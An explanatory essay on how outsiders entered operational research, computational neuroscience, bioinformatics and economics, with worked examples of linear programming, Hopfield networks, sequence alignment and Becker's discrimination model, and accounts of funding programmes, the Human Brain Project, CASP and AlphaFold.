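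### A profession with its own mathematics

Civilian operational research grew quickly. The first journal appeared in Britain in 1950, Americans founded a national society in 1952, and universities created chairs and degrees over the next two decades. Most wartime studies had needed only careful data collection and basic statistics, according to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, and the focus on advanced mathematics came later, with the civilian profession.

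Thomas attributes this to competition. During the war, hardly anyone else was analysing U-boat attacks. In industry, managers, accountants and consultants had been studying business problems for years, so scientists had to offer methods these people didn't already have. Linear programming, which finds the cheapest or most productive plan within fixed limits, was one such method.

Suppose two warehouses, A and B, hold 20 loads each, and two shops, X and Y, need 20 each. The costs per load are:

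| | To shop X | To shop Y |
|---|---|---|
| From warehouse A | $2 | $3 |
| From warehouse B | $4 | $9 |

The best plan sends A's loads to Y and B's to X, which costs 20 × $3 + 20 × $4 = $140. It doesn't use the cheapest route, which runs from A to X. Sending all of A's loads to X would force all of B's to go to Y, and the total would be 20 × $2 + 20 × $9 = $220. Anyone can check this by hand for two warehouses, but a company with fifty warehouses and a thousand shops needs an algorithm.

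To use the method, someone must already have decided what to minimise and know the costs. Williams's main contribution in 1941 was to show that Coastal Command was concentrating on the wrong targets. An algorithm for finding the best way to attack deep U-boats would not have shown that it should attack shallow ones instead. Much of the new theory was also harder to apply than linear programming. Game theory analyses decisions whose results depend on what other people choose. It interested academics, but according to Thomas it was almost always too abstract to use directly.

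### Ackoff's charge and the replies

Russell Ackoff, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a pioneer of operational research, came to believe that the profession had lost contact with real problems. *Paradigms and problem-solving in operations research* (Niiniluoto, 1984) quotes his verdict that the American field was "dead even though it has yet to be buried". In a 1972 address quoted in his obituary (INFORMS, 2009), Ackoff accused his colleagues of reducing messy situations to problems, problems to models, and models to mathematics. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), he blamed academic operational research for scattering and displacing practitioners and for ending the cooperation between disciplines. He also argued that the search for a single best solution no longer suited the situations that organisations faced.

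The essay *OR/MS* had made a similar complaint, that a third generation of academics cared more about publishable results than practical ones. Hansen (1989) disputed Ackoff's diagnosis, replying that the approach based on mathematical programming remained valid. Tomlinson (1981), in *Some dangerous misconceptions*, agreed that people had come to identify operational research with technique, but insisted that the work itself was about organisations coping with issues they did not fully understand.

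Economic conditions partly explain the British crisis of confidence. Kirby (2007), in *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, links it to the end of the long post-war boom, when companies shrank or closed their operational research groups. They might have done so even if the academics had stayed practical. Kirby also found that British researchers took up the criticism much more vigorously than most Americans did.

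One result was "soft" operational research, which uses diagrams and discussion to help people with conflicting aims agree on what their problem is. Some operational researchers, particularly in the United States, deny that work without a quantitative model belongs to the field. *Soft OR and Practice*, by Dyson, O'Brien and Shah, defends soft methods by examining the careers of 43 founders and showing that they worked closely with practical problems. This supports the claim that soft methods have precedents in the founders' work. It is weaker evidence that practical work made the founders successful, because less successful contemporaries may have been just as practical.

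Ackoff was wrong that the field had died, since airlines and logistics companies still use its methods. But Hansen's reply doesn't settle the complaint about disciplines, because a valid method can still attract only one kind of researcher. Blackett had to recruit physiologists and astrophysicists because nobody had trained in operational research. Once universities offered degrees in it, employers could hire graduates who already knew the standard methods, and had less reason to look for a physiologist.

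## Creating posts and funding, as computational neuroscience did

The war created posts for scientists in operational research, and many of those scientists left when it ended. In the 1980s, a theory borrowed from magnetism attracted physicists to the study of the brain, but they had no comparable source of jobs, and few neuroscience departments hired theorists. From 1994 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, paid for them to work in experimental laboratories. Universities increasingly gave them permanent posts in computational or theoretical neuroscience, which uses mathematics to explain how nervous systems work.

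### Equations for one nerve fibre

Neuroscience had some successful mathematics before the physicists came. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse, or spike, that travels along a nerve fibre. They had measured the currents in a squid's giant fibre, which is wide enough to hold a wire. For a patch of the fibre's membrane, the main equation is:

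C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current the experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each depends on a maximum conductance, g, and on how far V is from the voltage E at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the paths for sodium and potassium are open. They change with V, which produces the spike. A small rise in V lets sodium in, which raises V further, until the sodium path closes and potassium flows out.

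The equations describe a single fibre very well, but they don't explain what thousands of connected neurons can do together. In *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising*, Abbott (2008), the former particle physicist who learned neuroscience from Eve Marder, recalls that only a handful of theorists and unusually versatile experimentalists, scattered around the world, worked on such questions.

### Memory as a problem about magnets

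John Hopfield started as a solid-state physicist and had moved into molecular biology by 1974. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether memory could arise from many simple neurons acting together, as magnetism arises from many atoms. He pointed out that sound waves travel through a material whatever the exact forces between its atoms. If memory were similar, a theorist could ignore most details of real neurons.

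His network resembled a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet. Neighbouring atoms in an ordinary magnet all line up because they have less energy when they point the same way, but some pairs in a spin glass have less energy when they point in opposite directions. If atoms A and B should match, and B and C should match, but A and C should differ, no arrangement satisfies all three pairs. A large spin glass therefore has many stable but imperfect arrangements, in which turning any one atom would raise the energy.

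Hopfield used such stable arrangements as memories. Haim Sompolinsky, one of the physicists who took up the model, explained its appeal in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024). Physicists normally knew the forces and looked for the stable arrangements, whereas Hopfield chose the arrangements and then looked for forces that would make them stable.

In *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*, Kleinfeld (2024), a physicist who knew Hopfield at Bell Laboratories, notes that Shun-Ichi Amari published a model similar to Hopfield's in 1972. William Little had also noticed the likeness to magnets in the 1970s. But Hopfield stated the problem in terms of energy, at a time when many physicists were studying disordered magnets and had new methods to try. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used those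 methods to calculate how a large network would behave. Abbott writes that the "sheer beauty of this calculation" drew many physicists into the field, and that they arrived with "high confidence-to-knowledge ratios".

### Recovering a memory from part of it

Let each neuron, or unit, have the value 1 when it is active and −1 when it is quiet. To store the pattern (1, −1, 1), multiply its values in pairs to get the strength of each connection:

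- Units 1 and 2: W₁₂ = 1 × (−1) = −1
- Units 1 and 3: W₁₃ = 1 × 1 = 1
- Units 2 and 3: W₂₃ = (−1) × 1 = −1

Units that have the same value in the memory now encourage each other, and units with different values discourage each other. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the units' current values, the energy is:

E = −(W₁₂S₁S₂ + W₁₃S₁S₃ + W₂₃S₂S₃)

If the network starts from (1, −1, −1), the third unit is wrong. The network updates that unit by adding its inputs from the other two, each multiplied by the connection strength: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2. The total is positive, so the unit changes to 1.

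| State | W₁₂S₁S₂ | W₁₃S₁S₃ | W₂₃S₂S₃ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The network has recovered the memory, and the energy has fallen from 1 to −3. Updating any unit again changes nothing. In general, a unit changes only to match the sign of its total input. Each change lowers the energy, so the network must eventually stop changing, but it may not stop at the memory. For example, from (1, 1, −1), which has two errors, it reaches (−1, 1, −1), the memory with every value reversed.

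To store several memories, one adds up the connection strengths for each, which makes the memories interfere with one another. Hopfield simulated 100 neurons and found that they could nearly always recall five random memories exactly. With 15 memories, they recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. The physicists later calculated that a large network can store at most about 0.14 memories per neuron.

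### What the model left out

The network has only one type of neuron, while brains have many, and it ignores the timing of individual spikes. A unit can excite some of its partners and inhibit others, which a real neuron generally can't. The connections between two units are equally strong in both directions, which is also untrue of brains, but without that symmetry the energy wouldn't be guaranteed to fall at every step.

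Hopfield tested some of these simplifications. When he made every connection one-way, the network made more errors but still found stable states. This supported his expectation that the details would not matter much.

The usual analysis assumed a fixed list of memories and let connections grow as strong as necessary. But animals keep learning, and a real connection can only become so strong. Hopfield had tried limiting the strengths in 1982, and thought it useful that old memories then faded, since this kept the network from overloading. According to Abbott, Amit and Stefano Fusi showed in 1994 that the limit drastically reduces how much a continually learning network can remember. Amit had helped do the 1985 calculation that made the model famous, so at least one of the newcomers stayed long enough to correct a mistake his own field had made.

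The general approach has also had successes. In 1995 Sompolinsky and two colleagues proposed a network whose stable states form a continuous ring. Other researchers later realised that such a ring could represent the direction an animal is facing, and in 2015 Vivek Jayaraman and Johannes Seelig reported evidence of one in flies. Kleinfeld acknowledges the criticism that such matches between theory and experiment involve only simple behaviours.

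### Paying physicists to learn biology

A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a flood of physics papers after 1982 that had subsided by the 1990s. It calls the physicists' first ideas "metaphor more than science", but says that those who stayed were connecting their models to real cells and recordings. The physicists who stayed needed salaries while they learned biology, and the papers they could write most easily were of little use to biologists.

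Hopfield had seen early on that theorists would need experimenters nearby. In 1981, as a consultant to Bell Laboratories, he persuaded the company to start work in neuroscience and argued that the work needed experiments, even though the company mainly wanted better computing. Kleinfeld says the group later developed ways to watch living neurons with lasers and fluorescent dyes. Jayaraman used such methods to look for the ring in flies.

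The biggest effort to create posts began when Charles Stevens, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, suggested placing people trained in physics, mathematics, engineering or computer science in experimental laboratories. Hirsh Cohen, an applied mathematician who had become a grant officer at the Sloan Foundation, took up the idea. According to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*, Sloan gave $7 million over three years from 1994 to centres at Salk, Caltech, Brandeis, New York University and the University of California, San Francisco. In 1997 it renewed the grants for three more years.

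That was about $470,000 a year for each centre. Caltech received an equal share, $1.4 million, and planned to staff its centre with 11 faculty members and one new assistant professor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain-Study Center at Caltech Gets Funding*. Some centres hired faculty, but most of the money went to postdoctoral researchers. Abbott and Marder (2022) recall in *Remembering Hirsh Cohen and His Role in Developing Computational Neuroscience* that Cohen insisted on experimentalists as leaders so that the newcomers would become part of neuroscience.

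Fellows brought their own salaries, so they could spend their first months in a laboratory learning. Paul Miller, who directs the Brandeis centre, told The Transmitter that someone who hires from their main research grant needs a person who will be productive immediately. Ann Kennedy, a later fellow, said outside funding had helped her get a place in a Caltech laboratory because its head didn't have to risk his own money on her. The programme also held a four-day meeting each summer so that theorists who were the only ones in their laboratories could meet others.

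Sloan preferred starting programmes to supporting them indefinitely, so Cohen found another funder to take over. The foundation of Jerome Swartz, an engineer known for handheld barcode scanners, joined as co-sponsor in 2000. By 2007 it had added six centres, at San Diego, Cold Spring Harbor, Columbia, Yale, Princeton and Harvard.

### Where the fellows went

By 2008 the programme had supported almost 80 people who moved from other fields into faculty posts in neuroscience, according to Abbott. Abbott and Marder say it brought more than 100 postdocs into the field. These figures can't reliably show what share of the postdocs got faculty posts, because they come from different years, the second is only a minimum, and nobody seems to have published a full list that includes those who left.

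Brandeis University's *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis* is just as selective. It names 31 former trainees, 27 of whom teach at universities or lead research groups. The others include an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm and a scientist at a national laboratory. Several of the academics work in physics, mathematics or engineering departments, so neuroscience departments didn't have to create all the posts.

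The programme's effect is hard to separate from other influences. Abbott had joined the biology department at Brandeis in 1993, according to McGill University, so at least one university was hiring theorists before Sloan's money arrived. Physics also had far more new PhDs than openings in the early 1990s, which must have made a neuroscience fellowship more attractive. Still, the centres probably kept people in the field who would otherwise have left, because they offered time to learn and a group of colleagues just when the first enthusiasm had faded. At Cold Spring Harbor, almost all the theorists in 2003 were former fellows, according to the Swartz Foundation's *Del Mar, CA, July 26-29, 2003*.

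Textbooks helped the field train its own students. *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* (1991), by John Hertz, Anders Krogh and Richard Palmer, presented networks in a way that suited physicists. In *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2001), Peter Dayan and Abbott covered single cells, networks and learning in one course.

The Swartz Foundation ended the fellowships, apparently in 2025, because its assets had been shrinking for years. Miller told The Transmitter that by then probably every major research university had a professor with computational skills. A programme with a single donor is fragile, but this one lasted until universities were paying for the posts themselves.

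### How experimentalists came to accept theorists

In the 1990s neuroscientists often complained that theorists were out of touch with the data, but Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor told The Transmitter that he now very rarely hears this complaint. Abbott says experimentalists should want theorists because writing an explanation as equations can reveal inconsistencies that were not apparent in words, and because a theorist can reject bad ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them.

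Some experimentalists objected that theorists made few predictions. Abbott replied that explaining known facts is also valuable, and that some of the most celebrated successes in physics did this, such as the quantum explanation of the light that hydrogen gives off. He thought a good theory should also apply to systems other than the one it was built for. This matters because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any result its author already knows. Abbott's example of the visual cortex shows the difficulty, since theorists had produced many plausible models of its circuits without agreeing on one. He considered this variety a success because several mechanisms might operate together, but a sceptic could as easily say that the models had not been tested hard enough.

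*Computational and Theoretical Neuroscience* describes a workshop at the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. Participants supported programmes for people from the physical sciences, but suggested that teaching biologists quantitative methods might matter more. The two approaches can be combined, as they were at NYU's *Sloan-Swartz Center for Theoretical Visual Neuroscience*, which trained all its students in both experiment and theory.

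### Brain research and machine learning part ways

Hopfield's model attracted people who wanted to understand brains and people who wanted to build machines. At first they shared a conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (now NeurIPS), which began in Denver in 1987. The two groups used similar mathematics, but engineers judged a network by how well it performed a task, even if no brain could work that way, while neuroscientists required a model to agree with experimental measurements.

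In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how each connection in a network contributed to its error and adjusts the connection accordingly. It became the basis of modern machine learning, although most neuroscientists doubted that brains could use it in that form. As machine learning grew, it came to dominate NeurIPS, which had about 13,000 participants by 2019. Neuroscientists still presented work there, but they also had their own meetings. The annual Computational Neuroscience meeting was in its seventeenth year by 2008 (CNS, 2008). Cosyne, which Cohen helped to establish, began in 2004 and brought theorists together with experimentalists.

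After the separation, brain researchers had less contact with engineers, but they gained an audience that cared about biological evidence. Hopfield has been recognized for his contributions to both neuroscience and machine learning. The Society for Neuroscience gave him its prize for theoretical work in 2012 (SfN, 2024), and in 2024 he and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible.

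### The Human Brain Project

Computational neuroscience later received far more money than Sloan had offered, and many people in the field objected. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project to receive about €1 billion over ten years, much of it to come from national funders and other partners. Henry Markram, the Lausanne neuroscientist who led the project, hoped to simulate an entire human brain on a computer.

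Critics thought this premature, because nobody knew which details of real neurons a simulation needed. Hopfield had bet that most could be left out, while Markram wanted to include as many as possible. The quarrel became public in 2014, when the project's leaders planned to remove research on cognition from its core. That July, about 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. They criticised the project's narrow aims and how its leaders made decisions, asked for an independent review, and threatened a boycott.

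The signatories objected to one plan taking so much of the money. This was not simply a protest by experimentalists against theory, because one of the organisers, Alexandre Pouget, was a computational neuroscientist. The Sloan centres had let each laboratory choose its own problems, and a theorist who disliked Caltech's approach could apply to Brandeis. Sloan also had a smaller budget to argue over, so good design alone can't explain its better reception.

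In March 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. It recommended sharing leadership and restoring research on cognition, and the project reorganised. By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing services, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

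## Deciding whether newcomers serve or lead, as in bioinformatics

Computational neuroscientists eventually won posts where they could pursue their own theories. Computer scientists and mathematicians who moved into molecular biology became at least as necessary to the field they joined, but many biologists regarded them as technicians. They worked in bioinformatics, which uses computers to store, compare and interpret biological data. Newcomers who predicted protein structures fared better than others in bioinformatics because they could prove themselves in a public test.

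### From a printed atlas to the human genome

In 1977 nine out of ten biologists did their research without using a computer, according to Harvard Magazine's *DNA as Data* (2004). Much earlier, in 1965, Margaret Dayhoff, who had trained in quantum chemistry, published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure* with her colleagues Richard Eck and Robert Ledley. It was the first computer-based collection of protein sequences, which list each protein's amino acids in order. Related proteins have similar sequences, so a biologist with a new protein can look for a known relative and guess what the new one does.

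The physicist Walter Goad began a collection of DNA sequences at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and it grew into the public database GenBank. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science traces how he handled data to methods that physicists had developed for weapons work. Even so, Stevens (2013) writes in *Life Out of Sequence* that computers remained marginal in biology until about 1980.

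To compare two sequences, one has to decide where letters have changed and where evolution has added or removed some. In 1970 Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a way for a computer to find the best alignment. In a simple modern version, a matching pair of letters scores 1, a mismatch −1 and a gap −1. To align GCAT with GAT, the computer fills in a table:

| | – | G | C | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
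| – | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| G | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| A | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each cell holds the best score for the letters up to that point. The computer can reach a cell by a diagonal step, which pairs two letters, or by a step from the left or from above, which leaves a gap. For the cell where the two As meet, the diagonal step gives 0 + 1 = 1, the step from the left 0 − 1 = −1 and the step from above −1 − 1 = −2, so the computer enters 1. The last cell holds the best total, 2. Tracing the steps back from there pairs GCAT with G–AT, which has three matches and one gap.

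Two sequences of 100 letters have more than 10⁵⁸ possible alignments, but a computer can find the best one by filling in a table of only about 10,000 cells. In 1981 Temple Smith and Michael Waterman changed the scoring rules so that no cell falls below zero, which lets the computer find a similar stretch inside two otherwise unrelated sequences. In 1990 a program called BLAST made it practical to search whole databases. It looks for short, close matches and extends only those, so it is much faster but can miss distantly related sequences.

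A mathematician could improve methods for aligning sequences without knowing what any protein does, but choosing the scores those methods used required knowledge of biology. Dayhoff's group worked out scores by counting which amino acids had replaced which in closely related proteins. With badly chosen scores, a computer still finds the best-scoring alignment, but that alignment may have no biological meaning.

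Computer scientists were even more important to reading the human genome. Machines in the 1990s could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time, and the genome has about three billion, so a program had to join fragments by their overlaps, as GATTAC and TACCGA join to make GATTACCGA. The program may join the wrong pieces if TAC also occurs elsewhere, and the human genome contains many repeated sequences. Gene Myers, a computer scientist who had helped write BLAST, was pivotal in building the assembly program at the company Celera, according to ACGT's *101 questions with a bioinformatician #38*. Celera used the program on the fruit fly, mouse and human genomes.

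### Technicians or scientists

Biologists still produced the data and controlled most of the money, though they now depended on the newcomers. Lewis and Bartlett, in *Inscribing a Discipline*, interviewed British researchers between 2004 and 2008 about what this meant for bioinformatics. One interviewee used "bioinformaticians" for people who analysed other scientists' data, and "bioinformaticists" for the much smaller number who did their own research. A doctoral student said biologists came to him wanting a particular gene found, but he wanted to write programs that would let them find it themselves.

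A lecturer also complained to Lewis and Bartlett that computer scientists arrived with a "pet technique" they had worked on for ten years, and got money to apply it to biology whether or not it produced anything useful. Another interviewee, who had trained in computer science, thought bioinformatics counted as a discipline only when it used entirely new computational or mathematical approaches, and was otherwise a service. So newcomers were most likely to earn their independence through the work that biologists were most likely to find useless.

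A service can still be good for science. Biologists who use a program without understanding its algorithm have more time for biology, and many laboratories need somebody to run routine analyses. But routine analysis can require scientific judgement. Suppose a biologist compares 20,000 genes in 20 patients and 20 healthy people. Even if none of the genes is related to the disease, about 1,000 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A statistician who joins after the experiment can point out the problem but can't add patients to the study.

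In *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics*, Bartlett, Lewis and Williams (2016) report a survey sent to about 1,000 British academics in the field in 2010 and 2011, which 326 completed. Asked whether bioinformatics was a distinct discipline, 47.6% agreed and 27.3% disagreed. The figures for whether it was a service are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Respondents who called their own work biology were less likely to see bioinformatics as a discipline, while junior researchers were more likely to. The sample was self-selected, so these differences between groups are more informative than the overall percentages.

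### Authorship, promotion and departments

In the life sciences, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work and the last author leads the laboratory. Bioinformaticians are often listed in between. In *Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016), a senior lecturer said that universities urged people to join interdisciplinary teams but counted only first or last authorship for promotion and the national research assessment. Another researcher reported sometimes being left off papers altogether.

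Biology and computer science also reward different kinds of work. A funding manager explained that biologists get credit for journal papers, computer scientists for conference talks and proceedings, and bioinformaticians for software that other people use. A biology department that hires a mixed team may therefore judge half of the team's output worthless by the department's own standards. One curator of biological data had several papers in *Nature* and *Science*, yet was told to do "real experiments" to be successful.

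Lewis and colleagues collected complaints but did not compare promotion rates. Biologists in large teams also end up in the middle of author lists, and some bioinformaticians became professors. Still, the complaints fit how universities organise posts. In the 2010–2011 survey, about 61% of respondents said bioinformatics described their work, but only 21% worked in a department or centre devoted mainly to it. Someone with posts in both mathematics and biology counted as a biologist in the research assessment.

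Separate institutes solved part of this problem. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information opened in 1988 and the European Bioinformatics Institute in 1994, and both do research and run databases. But managers can separate the two kinds of work even inside a genomics centre. Stevens describes how the layout of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts favoured some activities as real science and made others look menial.

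### Training people in both subjects

If one person could master both biology and computing, it would matter less which department employed them. The leaders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA, wrote in 1998 that demand for such people greatly exceeded supply. The Sloan Foundation and the US Department of Energy were already offering fellowships to physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists, chemists and engineers who wanted to move into computational molecular biology, according to IUCr's *Catalyzing career transitions to computational molecular biology*.

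The newcomers worked among experimentalists, as in Sloan's neuroscience programme. Human Genome News' *Funding Opportunities* (1996) describes ten fellowships, each for two years in a molecular biology laboratory. Human Genome News' *Winners of Sloan Postdoctoral Fellowships Announced* (2001) reports that the scheme had supported up to ten people a year since 1995, and that the funders renewed it in 2001 for three more years. That is at most about 100 fellows in a decade. These announcements can't show how many stayed in biology, or whether they went on to lead research.

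Some of Lewis and Bartlett's interviewees doubted that anyone could be equally good at both subjects, and one had never met a leading researcher who was. But most of the interviewees had entered the field before universities taught it, and a collaboration may need only one person who knows enough of both subjects to notice when the others misunderstand each other.

### A blind test for protein structures

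A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, while reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, so biologists had long wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence. Many researchers claimed to have methods that worked, but their claims were hard to judge because anyone who already knows a protein's shape can adjust a method until it gives the right answer.

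In 1994 John Moult and his colleagues started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, to test the methods fairly. Every two years, according to CASP (2026), experimentalists supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to solve or publish. Anyone may register and submit predictions. Independent assessors, who can't compete in the categories they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models of about 150 targets.

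One of CASP's main measures scores a predicted protein structure from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and calculate the share of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom). The score is the average of the four shares. A prediction with shares of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% would score 70.

CASP was unusually fair to newcomers because it judged entrants only by how close their models came to the experimental structures. Elsewhere, a newcomer's paper usually suffers the pivot penalty and receives fewer citations, and a grant proposal has to convince a panel of specialists.

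### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

The AI company DeepMind won CASP at its first attempt, in 2018, with AlphaFold. AlphaFold's second version made a much larger advance in 2020, when many of its predicted structures rivalled experimental ones in accuracy, according to CASP. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts the second version's accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems.

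AlphaFold 2 relied on sequence alignment, which the newcomers had contributed earlier. Alignment lines up a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close together. The computational biologist Martin Steinegger suggested the large sequence collection that DeepMind used for these alignments.

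Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, for designing new proteins. Jumper was less of an outsider than DeepMind, since he had written his doctoral thesis on protein folding. He now sits on CASP's scientific advisory board.

After the 2018 result, Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, described a "broad sense of existential angst" among his fellow specialists, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. They feared that companies would do the best research and leave little for universities. In 2024, DeepMind did at first keep AlphaFold 3's trained parameters confidential. By then AlQuraishi had helped found OpenFold, which reproduces AlphaFold's advances openly. Drug companies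 that did not want to depend on Google paid for its computing power.

The fear has only partly come true. A team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories at the 2026 CASP conference in Rome, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), which is based on information the centre supplied. The team ran several prediction programs and selected the best of the resulting models. Universities can apparently still compete, at least when they have access to a supercomputer.

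### What the test required

CASP worked because its question was well posed. The input is an amino acid sequence, the output is a set of atomic positions, and anyone can measure how far a prediction is from the experimental structure. Biophysicists, crystallographers and biochemists had defined the problem this way long before DeepMind arrived. They had also been depositing experimental structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, which gave DeepMind training examples. Experimentalists kept producing new structures and were willing to withhold them for a few months so that predictions could be tested blind.

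Many biological problems lack at least one of these conditions, and biologists reasonably object when people expect another AlphaFold wherever there is a lot of data. Difficulties remain even within CASP. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, reports that predicting the fold of a single protein domain (a compact section of a protein) is nearly solved. But CASP's organisers list antibodies bound to their targets as a major failure for current methods. Some proteins also move between several shapes, so no single structure is the right answer.

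Data can be scarce even when the question is clear. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures, but perhaps only 10,000 show a protein bound to a drug-like molecule, according to Inc. Russia. Five drug companies let researchers train OpenFold's model on about 20,000 of their private structures. After this training, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to over half, though the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

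If there is no existing answer to hide from entrants, competition organisers may have to create one. The AIntibody competition asked entrants to design or rank antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. The organisers then had to make and test 511 antibodies from 29 organisations, according to Aureka (2026), a company that won one of the three challenges. That costs far more than waiting for a structure that someone was already going to solve.

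Other questions aren't yet defined well enough to test. What a gene does, for example, can depend on the cell, the organism's age and the other genes present, and biologists may disagree about what a complete answer would contain. A computer scientist can't settle that by submitting a better model, so the two groups first have to work out what they want to predict and how they would know if they were wrong. That requires biologists to treat the newcomer as a colleague from the start.

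## Avoiding rejection by the host field

Biologists sometimes treated bioinformaticians as technicians, but still needed them. Newcomers have a harder time in fields whose specialists don't think they need outside help. Economists who studied law, politics and family life from the 1950s onward met hostility, but changed the way many people in those fields work. Physicists who began studying markets in large numbers in the 1990s also met hostility, and most economists still ignore them. Psychologists did better in economics because they tested economists' own assumptions in experiments that economists could repeat.

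### How an economist explains prejudice

Economic imperialism is the extension of economics beyond its traditional topics, such as markets and consumer choice. Lazear, an economist who took part in this expansion, defends it in *Economic Imperialism* (1999) and credits it to three habits. Economists assume that people maximise something. They look for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. And they ask whether the result is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

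Gary Becker, who did more than anyone to bring economics into sociology, used all three in a 1957 book on racial discrimination. He gave each employer a discrimination coefficient, *d*. An employer prejudiced against black workers acts as if hiring one costs *d* dollars more than the wage, and so is indifferent between a black worker and an equally able white one when:

W_white = W_black + d

Suppose white workers earn $20 an hour and four employers each need 100 workers. Their coefficients are $0 for A, $1 for B, $3 for C and $6 for D. Black workers go first to the employers who mind least, and the wage gap has to be just large enough to persuade the last employer who hires them:

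| Black workers | Employers who hire them | Wage gap per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | $0 |
| 150 | A and B | $1 |
| 250 | A, B and C | $3 |

The average coefficient is $2.50 in every row, so the gap doesn't depend on average prejudice. The model predicts smaller gaps where there are fewer black workers, and it predicts that prejudice costs money. In the second row, D pays $20 an hour for work that is available for $19, an extra $100 an hour for 100 workers. Less prejudiced rivals should eventually drive D out of business, and the gap should close.

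Lazear acknowledges that wage gaps have lasted much longer than this implies. He takes the mismatch as a reason to look for other explanations, such as prejudice among customers or discrimination before people start work. That is a fair defence of the method, but Becker's model takes the prejudice as given, and many sociologists most want to know where it comes from.

### Success in law and finance

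Lazear judges economic imperialism by whether it influences other people's work, which he calls a market test. It passes this test easily in law. He cites a count by William Landes and Richard Posner, two leaders of the economic approach to law, in which law journals cited particular economists 283 times between 1976 and 1980 and 2,227 times between 1986 and 1990.

One of Lazear's examples suggests why lawyers found economics useful. A builder agrees to build a woman a house for $200,000. It is worth $250,000 to her. Another client then offers him $300,000 for a job that would cost him the same effort, and he can do only one. A replacement builder would charge the woman $400,000. (The sums are invented.)

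If a court makes the builder pay the extra $200,000 that a replacement would cost, breaking the contract leaves him with $100,000, so he builds the client's house. If he owes only the $50,000 she loses by not having the house, he takes the other job and keeps $250,000. He is then $50,000 better off, and she is no worse off. Lazear concludes that courts should award the smaller of the two sums. Many legal scholars disliked the idea that law should pursue efficiency rather than justice, but courts have to set damages somehow, so economists were answering a question that lawyers already faced.

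Economists succeeded differently in business schools, where the management professors who taught finance had mostly described banks and other institutions and rejected economic theory. Lazear writes that financial economists have replaced these professors "almost to the person". This passes his market test, but it shows that economists won the posts, not that they persuaded the people who had held them. Influence is also a poor measure of truth, since a field can adopt a mistaken idea.

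### Why anyone votes

Economists had more trouble explaining why people vote. A person who maximises utility should vote only if *pB* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is what the better result is worth to the voter, and *C* is the cost of voting. If *p* is one in 10 million and *B* is $10,000, *pB* is a tenth of a cent. Under this model hardly anyone should vote, yet more than half of eligible Americans usually vote for president.

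In 1974 the political scientists John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed that people vote because they ignore how likely each outcome is and avoid the one they would regret most. A wasted trip to the polls costs a few dollars' worth of time, while staying at home could cost thousands if one vote would have decided the election. Lazear counts this as economic reasoning because the voter is still minimising something, in this case the greatest possible regret.

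Donald Green and Ian Shapiro attacked such repairs in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They argued that the economic approach had taught political scientists little about how politics works, because its users cared more about the method than the problem. When a prediction failed, theorists adjusted the assumptions until the theory fitted, and they often tested it only against cases likely to support it. Lazear's own account partly supports them, since he says that economists who find apparently irrational behaviour revise their theories but almost never give up maximisation.

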